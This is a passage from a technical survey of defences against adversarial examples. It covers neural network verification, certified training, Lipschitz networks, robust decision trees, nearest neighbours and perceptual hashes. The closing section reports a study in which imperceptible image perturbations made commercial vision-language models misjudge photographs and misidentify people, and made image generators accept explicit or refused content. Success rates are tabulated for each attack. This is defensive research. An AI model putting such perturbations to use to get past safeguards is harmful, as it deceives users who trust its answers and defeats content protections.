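| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
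| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves few ReLUs uncertain. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and 77 of their problems remained unsolved at a perturbation budget of only 1/255. The benchmark excluded images that simple linear bounds could handle, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher.

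Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, none from Vibecheck and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems but solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 ones. The perfect transformer score is somewhat suspect, because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples and warned that the remaining images might not expose faulty proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

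### Training on the bound

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by using the bound itself as the training loss. For each image, the trainer propagates the whole perturbation budget through the network. The loss then assumes that the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out how this relates to adversarial training:

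loss found by PGD ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations an attack finds, but the true worst-case loss may remain high. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value guarantees that the worst-case loss for that image is also low. Trainers begin with a very small perturbation budget and raise it gradually, because the bounds are initially so wide that training tends to fail.

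*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with tighter bounds tended to produce networks with lower certified accuracy. Yet on a fixed MNIST network trained in the ordinary way, the same tighter methods certified more images than interval bounds did.

Part of the explanation is that tight bounds are hard to optimise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the problem to losses that jump, have kinks and react strongly to small changes in the weights. CROWN, for example, usually sets the slope α to 0 or 1 depending on whether a ReLU's input range extends further below or above zero. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously. The paper proposes smoothing the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights.

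Training on intervals also changes the network's weights so that its intervals become tighter. For example, a network can compute y = 2x₂ as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which gives a loose interval because interval arithmetic doesn't cancel the x₁ terms, or as ReLU(2x₂), which gives the exact interval. A loss based on intervals favours weights of the second kind. This restriction makes it harder to fit the data, and pure interval training greatly reduces clean accuracy.

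Recent methods therefore mix the two sides of the inequality. MTL-IBP adds them with weights:

α · (loss from intervals) + (1 − α) · (loss found by PGD)

SABR instead finds an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it. Neither training loss is a true upper bound, so a verifier has to certify the network after training. Melis and colleagues replace the PGD term in such a mixture with a comparison to an adversarially trained teacher network. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

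How much the newer methods improve on plain interval training depends on the perturbation budget. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the configurations they highlight reach a certified accuracy of 55.99% with plain interval training and 64.54% with MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the certified accuracies are nearly equal, at 35.35% and 35.27%, but MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about three points higher.

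They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the results. Tuning on held-out training images gave worse combinations of clean and certified accuracy in almost every case. Some of that drop may instead occur because holding out a fifth of the training images can leave fewer to learn from.

### Lipschitz networks

Another approach is to limit how fast the outputs can change, so that a certificate needs only one ordinary pass through the network. A network F has Lipschitz constant K if a perturbation δ never moves its vector of class scores by more than K times the perturbation's length:

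‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ K · ‖δ‖₂

The certified radius follows from the margin M, the winning class's lead over the runner-up. The perturbation closes this lead most efficiently if it lowers the winner's score and raises the rival's by the same amount a. The score vector then moves by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, while the lead shrinks by 2a. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 times the movement of the scores, or √2 · K · ‖δ‖₂. The answer cannot change as long as this is less than M, which gives

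R = M / (√2 · K)

With K = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 0.5, the margin M is 0.7 and the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.49. For ℓ∞ perturbations, with changes in the scores also measured in ℓ∞, the same argument gives a certified radius of M / (2K).

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless K is small. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary 56-layer network classifies with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

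Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so designers multiply the layers' constants to get an upper bound. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and a weight matrix increases it by at most a factor called its spectral norm. In an ordinary network, the bound can be far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give K = 1,024, even if the network never stretches any perturbation that much.

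The product works much better when the matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In the two-input network, for example, the first matrix is orthogonal apart from a factor of √2, and the output layer also has a constant of √2, so K = 2. The output is 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. Every point in the original input range is within 0.142 of this point, so y cannot fall below 1 − 2 × 0.142, or about 0.72. This proves the statement that could not be proved with intervals.

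Designers have several ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix I makes W only approximately orthogonal, so it does not fix K exactly. The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ into an exactly orthogonal one, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ. *LipNeXt* avoids such conversions by updating the orthogonal matrices directly, so that each training step approximately multiplies W by another orthogonal matrix. It also replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which preserve length exactly.

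Training must also produce large margins, because a network with K = 1 and tiny margins can only certify radii too small to be useful. The loss therefore penalises margins below √2 · K · ε. Transformers are difficult to certify because standard attention multiplies functions of the input together, and its rate of change has no upper limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

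The formula for R is exact, but software can apply it wrongly. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the certifier of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius. A more general risk is that a common method for estimating a layer's spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large.

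### Training on generated images

Altstidl and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2024 that images from diffusion models help certified training as well as adversarial training. Their preprint, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), tested four methods, and generated images could improve all of them. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy rose by 3.95 points to 69.05% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and by 1.39 points to 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The ℓ∞ result came from SortNet, a network built to limit how much ℓ∞ changes to its input can alter its output.

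As in adversarial training, the extra images seem to work partly by preventing memorisation. Removing dropout lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% without the extra images, but raised it from 41.32% to 41.78% with them. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images also help because they are easier to classify on average, which lets the network learn a robust boundary instead of fitting unusual images. Training on generated images alone gave worse results than mixing them with real ones.

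Later Lipschitz networks gained more from generated images. A LipNeXt model with 256 million weights has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 36/255 when trained without them and 79.2% with them. At radius 108/255 (about 0.42), accuracy rises from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues expect the benefit to have limits. They cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain needs twice as much data as the last.

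### Certified and robust accuracy compared

The table lists recent results from methods that do not use sampling. The LipNeXt models for CIFAR-10 used generated images, while those for ImageNet did not. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified training (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54% | 66.04% |
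| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified training (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet with generated images | – | 41.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Certified training (Kaulen and colleagues) | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | *LipNeXt* | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | *LipNeXt* | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | *LipNeXt* | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | *LipNeXt* | 41.0% | 22.4% |

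At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, 32 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The verification results suggest that loose proofs explain little of this gap. For the network with a certified accuracy of 35.49%, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.34% of the test images, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.83%. The network is much less robust than an adversarially trained one because it was made easy to verify.

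At 2/255, verification is more of a bottleneck. A wider version of the same network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images even with 1,000 seconds for each, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at radius 0.42. At the slightly larger radius of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 77.65% for DiffPure under attack, and Chen and colleagues certified 70.7% with randomised smoothing. Smoothing is further ahead on ImageNet, where Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. LipNeXt's advantage is speed, since it certifies an image in one pass through the network, while smoothing needs thousands.

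On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, although adding layers beyond 32 helped little. But on a 224 × 224 image, that radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255. The best adversarially trained ImageNet network in the tables by Croce and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 59.68% at 4/255, a radius six times as large. Most work on ℓ∞ certificates uses datasets no larger than Tiny ImageNet.

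## Why do these defences help less when the function is not a neural network?

Each of these defences relies on features of neural networks that many other functions lack, such as adjustable weights, useful gradients or layers. On another kind of function, a defence may do nothing or even reduce robustness. But simpler functions sometimes allow a better defence. For a single decision tree, a short calculation gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, which is rarely possible for a large network.

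How much these defences help depends largely on whether the function learns from data. Decision trees, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers do, so a defender can change how they are trained. Classical perceptual hashes, malware signatures and hand-written rules are fixed, so there is no training to change.

The defences have different requirements:

- Adversarial training needs adjustable parameters and an affordable search for the worst perturbation of each training example.
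- Purification needs a good generative model of the inputs. It also needs a function that tolerates small changes, because a purified input is never quite identical to the original.
- Bound propagation needs layers, because it computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before.
- Randomised smoothing only needs someone to evaluate the function many times.

Purification is awkward to apply to decision trees because their inputs are mostly table rows, such as bank transactions or records of network traffic. The columns mix numbers with categories, and the value in one column can limit the value in another. In traffic records, for example, the number of packets limits the number of bytes. A purifier would have to produce rows that respect these limits. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) lists purification among the defences for tree ensembles that still need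 research.

### What smoothing can certify

Smoothing works with any function, but the radius it can certify varies greatly, as two functions of a single number x show.

Suppose a rule returns A when x is above zero and B otherwise. At x = 0.8, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays above zero with probability Φ(0.8/0.5) = Φ(1.6), or 94.5%. The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(0.8/σ)) = 0.8

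The certified radius exactly equals the distance to the threshold at every noise level, because σ cancels. With 100,000 votes, sampling error lowers the certified radius to about 0.79. Smoothing works here, but it is unnecessary for a defender who can read the rule and see that x is 0.8 above zero.

Now suppose the answer alternates in stripes, with A for x between 0 and 0.01, B between 0.01 and 0.02, then A again. With σ = 0.5, the noise scatters the copies over about a hundred of these stripes, so they land in A and B almost equally often. The share of A differs from one half by less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. No realistic number of votes can establish a winner, so the defender abstains and certifies nothing.

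Much weaker noise would help a little. In the middle of a stripe, the nearest border is 0.005 away. With σ = 0.001, almost every copy stays inside the stripe, and 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.0038. That is close to the true distance, so the small certificate reflects how fragile the function is.

Tree ensembles can behave a bit like the second function. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe glitches, where a small, steady rise in one input makes the output jump one way and then back. In their example, a college rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They found glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a breast-cancer model they trained themselves, the predicted risk dropped sharply and rose again within a tiny range of one measure of cell shape. Three oncologists confirmed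 that this was an anomaly.

Checking whether an ensemble of decision trees has any glitches is NP-complete, even when each tree is only four levels deep. Smoothing can remove an isolated glitch without finding it. If the noise is much wider than the glitch, most noisy copies of the input fall outside it and determine the majority vote. This helps when the glitch is a mistake, but smoothing also erases narrow patterns that matter.

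### Attacks on trees

A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each branching point until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Consider a small tree that checks transactions using two inputs between 0 and 1:

- If x₁ ≤ 0.5, the answer is "fraud".
- If x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.6, the answer is "legitimate".
- If x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.6, the answer is "fraud".

The tree classifies a transaction with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8 as "fraud". Tiny changes leave the transaction in the same leaf, so the gradient is zero. Changing only one input, by any amount, doesn't change the classification. But moving both inputs by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.6, changes it to "legitimate". An attack that follows gradients would fail, even though the tree is not robust to a change of this size.

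Real systems usually combine many trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on different random samples of the data. A boosted ensemble adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. XGBoost is a popular program for building boosted ensembles.

Rajhans and Khawarev attacked both kinds of ensemble on data about phishing websites and network intrusions. They measured accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per input. The ZOO attack estimates gradients by changing inputs slightly and measuring how the loss changes. HopSkipJump uses only the final labels, and Square Attack is the random search also included in AutoAttack.

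| Model and data | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost, intrusions | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Random forest, intrusions | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

XGBoost looks almost perfectly robust on the phishing data when ZOO is the only attack used. Raising ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 made no difference there, because the gradients it estimates inside a leaf stay near zero. This has the same effect as gradient masking, although nobody designed it as a defence. Testing a tree with methods made for networks can therefore easily lead people to overestimate its robustness.

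Chen (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Models and Their Applications*, describes an exact attack on tree ensembles by Kantchelian and colleagues. It turns the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each comparison and each leaf. Its constraints ensure that the altered input reaches exactly one leaf in every tree and that the comparison results across all the trees are consistent with a single input. Another constraint requires the leaf values to add up to a wrong answer. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the constraints.

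Finding the exact smallest perturbation that fools a tree ensemble can take exponential time. When the search finishes, it shows how much other attacks overestimate the perturbation needed. On an ensemble of 1,000 trees that separates handwritten twos from sixes, a strong black-box attack needed an average ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.168, while the true minimum averaged 0.064. The exact search timed out on an ensemble of 300 deeper trees.

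### Training robust trees

Decision trees are usually trained greedily. At each branching point, the algorithm tries every input feature and threshold, keeps the split that best separates the classes, and never revisits the choice. A popular defence keeps this procedure but scores each split by how well it separates the classes under attack.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) illustrates the idea with ten points. The best ordinary split classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can push those eight across it, reducing the accuracy to zero. A split on the other input still classifies seven correctly under any perturbation of the same size.

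Finding the exact worst case takes a lot of computation. An attacker can move each example within ε of the threshold to either side, so 30 such examples allow more than a billion combinations, and training has to consider them for every possible split. For boosted trees, the method checks only four cases and uses the worst of their scores: the examples all stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or all switch sides.

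The approximation is crude but often effective. On MNIST, the average perturbation needed to fool a 200-tree ensemble rose from 0.072 to 0.373 under a black-box attack, while accuracy stayed at 98.0%. Under the exact attack, the perturbation needed on twos and sixes rose from 0.064 to 0.315. Results on tabular data were more mixed. On one genetic dataset, the average smallest perturbation rose only from 0.034 to 0.054, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

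Adding adversarial examples to the training data, as in adversarial training for networks, is less reliable for boosted trees. When Kantchelian and colleagues did this while building a boosted ensemble, it became more robust to attacks that change few input features but less robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Chen's plausible explanation is that boosting never changes the trees it has already built, so adversarial examples found late in training affect only the later trees. In a network, every update can change all the weights.

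Rajhans and Khawarev avoided this problem by retraining whole ensembles. They ran Square Attack on training examples at the largest budget, added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set, and trained again. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On the intrusion data, the random forest's accuracy under attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost's rose by 0.075. But the random forest's accuracy under attack on the phishing data fell from 0.769 to 0.720, perhaps because the perturbations used in training were too large.

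These gains are probably overstated. The test used the same attack that had produced the training examples, with only 150 queries per input. The altered copies were also made once, against the old model, whereas adversarial training for networks makes new ones after every update. But on the intrusion data, XGBoost also improved somewhat against the other two attacks, so part of the gain may be real. Running the exact attack on a sample of inputs would measure the gains more reliably, and Chen's results suggest this may be feasible for ensembles of a few hundred trees.

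Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured robust accuracy with the exact method. They compared ordinary forests with several defences, including GROOT, a faster robust splitting rule. They chose a separate perturbation budget for each dataset.

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary forest, robust accuracy | GROOT forest, robust accuracy | GROOT forest, clean accuracy |
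|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Radar signals | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Census income | 0.0033 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On the fraud data, robust splitting fixed almost all of the problem and added only about two seconds to training. The attack budget there was tiny, so the ordinary forest must have relied on extremely fine distinctions. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen each budget so that an attack would succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classified correctly. The much larger drop in this test suggests that an ordinary forest's robustness depends heavily on its settings. On the census data, the ordinary forest had no such problem for robust splitting to fix.

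For a single small tree, a defender can do better than any greedy rule. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) use the fact that a perturbed example can reach only certain leaves, and the attacker succeeds if any of them has the wrong label. They write this condition directly into the training problem, which turns the min-max objective of adversarial training into an ordinary minimisation with no inner attack. A solver then chooses the input and threshold for every split and the label for every leaf together.

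With enough time, the solver finds the most robust tree of a given depth and proves that no better one exists for the training data. Vos and Verwer obtained such proofs for trees of depth two on six datasets. These trees have at most four leaves, so they suit only simple tasks. The greedy methods were close to optimal, which is reassuring for trees too large for any solver.

Vos and Verwer also give a limit on accuracy under attack that applies to every classifier, including neural networks. If an attacker can move two examples with different labels to the same point, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Pairing up as many such examples as possible, with no example used twice, therefore gives a minimum number of errors that no defence can reduce.

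### Exact proofs for trees

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that verifying a single tree takes time proportional to its number of nodes. Each leaf covers a box, which is a range of values for each feature. The verifier measures the distance from the input to every box with a different label and takes the smallest. In the fraud example, the only "legitimate" box has x₁ above 0.5 and x₂ at or below 0.6. To reach it from (0.4, 0.8), x₁ must rise by just over 0.1 and x₂ must fall by 0.2, so the exact ℓ∞ distance is 0.2.

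An ensemble is harder because the attacker needs one input that reaches a suitable leaf in every tree at once. Chen and colleagues draw this as a graph:

1. Make a point for each leaf that some allowed perturbation can reach.
2. Connect two points from different trees if their boxes overlap.
3. Look for cliques, which are groups of points that are all connected to one another, with one point from each tree.

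If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes in the group share a region. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) explains that each such group, called a clique, therefore corresponds to one possible output of the ensemble. The ensemble is robust at this input if no clique's leaf values add up to a wrong answer.

The number of cliques can grow exponentially with the number of trees. If an attacker can reach two leaves in each of 200 trees, there may be up to 2²⁰⁰ cliques. Exact verification of ensembles is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Chen and colleagues therefore also developed a faster method that merges the trees in small groups and adds up the worst result from each group. This method may underestimate robustness but never overestimates it, and the defender can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound.

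They used this method to prove that a 200-tree ensemble correctly classifies 78% of MNIST test images under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.2. Checking each image took 12.6 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for integer programming. The ensemble is not necessarily more robust than a network. The MNIST network from Mądry's group kept 89.3% accuracy under attack at a larger budget of 0.3, although that accuracy was not proved to hold against every perturbation.

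An exact method also does not make a model robust by itself, but it lets a defender find a weakness before an attacker does, without wondering whether a better attack exists. For example, exact verification showed that the ordinary forest's accuracy on the fraud data fell to 0.10. Gerlach and colleagues found that verification time rises steeply with the depth and number of trees, and that forests trained with fast robust methods took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

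Trees are harder to defend in that the methods made for neural networks transfer badly to them, but robust splitting and box-based proofs can replace those methods. For small ensembles, these replacements give stronger guarantees than are usually possible for a neural network of useful size.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) copies the label of the closest training example, while k-NN takes a vote among the k closest. These classifiers have no weights to adjust, but a defender can change which examples they store.

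Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, tested a straightforward version of adversarial training in which they attacked each training example once and added the altered copy to the training set with its original label. This made the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier less robust on eight of nine datasets.

For example, suppose one example of class A is at 0 and one of class B is at 0.4. The boundary lies at 0.2, so an input at 0 has to move by 0.2 before its label changes. Attacking both examples adds a copy of A at 0.21 and a copy of B at 0.19. The nearest example of class B is now at 0.19, so the boundary next to the input moves to 0.095, which cuts the classifier's robustness at this point by more than half.

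Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning instead. The defender chooses a radius r and removes the fewest training examples needed to keep any two examples with different labels at least 2r apart. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to remove. For three or more, this is NP-hard, but a simple approximation still guarantees the separation. The defender can then train any classifier on the remaining examples.

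Each ratio in the table is the average perturbation needed to fool a classifier with a defence, divided by the average needed without it. A ratio above 1 means that the defence helped. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios over the nine datasets, and it also includes the robust splitting rule for trees.

| Classifier | Adversarial training | Adversarial pruning | Robust splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
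| 1-NN | 0.61–1.05 | 1.19–4.69 | – |
| 3-NN | 0.68–1.06 | 1.13–3.31 | – |
| Decision tree | 0.85–2.36 | 1.19–4.51 | 1.09–5.86 |
| Random forest | 0.87–1.19 | 1.04–3.59 | 0.92–1.92 |

Pruning helped every classifier on every dataset. Adversarial training helped single trees and forests on six datasets each, but usually by less than pruning did. The results for 1-NN and single trees are especially reliable because Yang and colleagues used an exact attack. Each training example or leaf sets the label for a region with flat sides, so the attack finds the closest point in every region with a different label and keeps the nearest of these points. 3-NN and forests have too many regions to search, so the attack checks only a few promising ones.

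However, the ratios cover only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so they don't show how much pruning reduces accuracy. Removing examples near the boundary can easily cause new mistakes there. The tests also used only two-class problems, with each image compressed to 25 numbers.

In theory, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier can be very fragile or very robust, depending on the data. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) examines regions where either label can occur. If k stays fixed as the training set grows, any small neighbourhood in such a region eventually contains spots where all k nearest examples have one label and spots where they all have the other. The distance an input must move to change the classifier's answer therefore shrinks towards zero, even if accuracy stays high.

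A much larger k removes the problem, but Wang and colleagues' proof requires k to grow like √(d · n · log n) for n examples with d inputs. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that is about 23,000 neighbours, ignoring a constant factor. They suggested a more practical method, which prunes the training set to keep examples whose labels are clear from their surroundings. For 1-NN, it mostly matched or beat adversarial training.

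A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier does much better if the classes don't overlap. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose the nearest example of the correct class is at a distance of 3.0 and the nearest of any other class is at 3.8. Moving the input by a distance v changes each of these distances by at most v, so the gap of 0.8 shrinks by at most 2v. The answer therefore cannot change until v reaches 0.4, which is the certified ℓ2 radius.

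A comparison of 1-NN with TRADES used 45 tasks, each with two CIFAR-10 classes. TRADES was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, with its settings tuned separately for each task.

| Test | 1-NN | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| ℓ∞ attack, budget 8/255 | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| ℓ2 attack, budget 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% |

TRADES did better than 1-NN against the attack it had trained for, but worse against the other attack. In a separate test, 1-NN had higher accuracy under an ℓ2 attack than almost all of 69 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench.

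Hagai and Weiss understate the change when they describe the ℓ2 perturbations as only slightly different from those used in training. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget allows, and many more. The score of 53.0% is also unimpressive for a two-class task, since a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack.

The comparison is still evidence against adversarial training, because TRADES did much worse than that useless classifier. It is weaker evidence for 1-NN, and Hagai and Weiss don't recommend classifying images by comparing raw pixels. They suggest using nearest neighbours in some other feature space. But if a neural network computes the features, the attacker can target the network, and the guarantee holds for the original image only if there is a limit on how far a small perturbation can move the features.

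### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash turns a picture into a short string of bits, designed to stay nearly the same when the picture is resized or recompressed. Online platforms use these hashes to recognise pictures they already know to be illegal or copyrighted. A classical hash computes the bits with fixed arithmetic, for example by shrinking the picture and comparing the brightness of neighbouring areas. A neural hash uses a network trained to give altered copies similar strings.

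Both kinds of hash cope well with everyday changes such as recompression but poorly with changes designed to defeat them. Researchers have altered pictures so that the hashes no longer match, although people still recognise the pictures. They have also produced unrelated pictures with the same hash, including for NeuralHash, a neural hash Apple announced in 2021.

Neural and classical hashes differ more in how a defender can respond. A defender can adversarially train a neural hash and limit its Lipschitz constant, but an attacker can compute its gradients in the ordinary way. A classical hash has no weights to retrain. Its rounding to bits hides some gradients, but the history of gradient masking suggests that this gives little lasting protection.

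A defender can adjust a classical hash mainly by changing how many bits may differ in a match. A looser limit catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures. For a 64-bit hash with independent, evenly split bits, two unrelated pictures differ in at most 10 bits about once in 100 million comparisons. With a million known pictures on the list, about 1% of innocent uploads would match one of them by chance. If the limit is 20 bits, an innocent upload would match about 1,800 pictures on average. Bits in real hashes are not fully independent, so the exact numbers vary, but loosening the limit can clearly add only a little robustness before false matches become too common.

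Simple arithmetic makes some exact proofs possible. Suppose each bit records which of two neighbouring areas is brighter on average. An ℓ∞ perturbation of ε can change the difference between the areas by at most 2ε, so a bit with a larger difference cannot flip. If at most six bits can flip, and hashes match when they differ in up to ten bits, a perturbed copy of the picture is certain to match. Proving the same for a neural hash would require the bounds used for neural networks. The proof applies only to small pixel changes, not to cropping, rotating or covering part of the picture.

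Smoothing and purification can also work with a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes by design. A defender could test many noisy copies of an upload and certify the majority result. But the certificate would cover an ℓ2 radius, which allows only a tiny change per pixel when spread across a large picture.

### Signatures and hand-written rules

An exact signature, such as a cryptographic hash of a known malicious file, matches only identical copies of that file. Changing a single bit gives a different hash. Purification would not help because the purified file would not match either.

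Smoothing would do harm, because every noisy copy of a malicious file would fail to match the signature and the vote would be unanimous that the file is clean. The certificate would be valid and as large as the number of votes allows, but it would certify the wrong answer. The signature matches only a tiny region of the space of possible files, and smoothing removes that region just as it removes an isolated glitch from a tree ensemble.

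By contrast, it is easy to see how far an input is from escaping a hand-written rule with a numerical threshold. If a service blocks accounts that send more than 100 messages an hour, an account sending 130 can escape the rule by sending 30 fewer. A rule that combines several conditions is in effect a small decision tree, so the same box calculation gives the exact distance.

Knowing how far an input is from a rule's limit doesn't make the rule harder to evade. If the limit is 100 messages, a spammer can send exactly 100. Lowering it to 50 would halve what each account can send, but it would also block more ordinary users. A rule is harder to evade if it depends on something the attacker can't easily change, such as the age of the account. The person writing the rule has to choose what it depends on, because none of the defences designed for neural networks can make that choice.

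## Do the defences protect the systems now being deployed?

Most of the robustness figures so far come from small images of single objects. Deployed systems process whole web pages, speech and network traffic, and the few tests on such inputs suggest that only part of the protection carries over. When the attacker knew about the defence, a shopping agent chose correctly on 10% to 81% of attacked pages, depending on the purifier. Certificates are more useful for network traffic than for large images, because the attacker can change far fewer input values. Attack methods about ten years old still fool commercial models.

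### Commercial models that read images

Vision-language models are language models that accept images as well as text. People ask them whether a news photograph is real or which product to buy, and often trust the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the abuse of this trust "authority laundering". The model perceives a different picture from the one the user sees, so an accurate report of what it perceives misleads the user. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because its answer breaks none of its rules.

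Their May 2026 study covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, along with related image generators. The tests in the table used a budget of 8/255.

| Attacker's aim | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model call a genuine historical photograph fake | 8 photographs, six models | 37.5–100% |
| Stop a model from recognising a public figure | 90 images, four models | 84.4–95.6% |
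| Make a model name a chosen other person | 90 images, four models | 22.2–54.4% |
| Make an image generator accept an explicit picture it would refuse | 100 images, three models | 82–94% |
| Make an image generator depict a public figure it would refuse to depict | 100 images, one model | 86% |

The identity tests left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they normally decline to name people in pictures. That policy gives some protection, but it is unreliable. Both models declined to name the man in an altered news article about an arrest, but both named the wrong man every time when shown an altered article about an actor's death.

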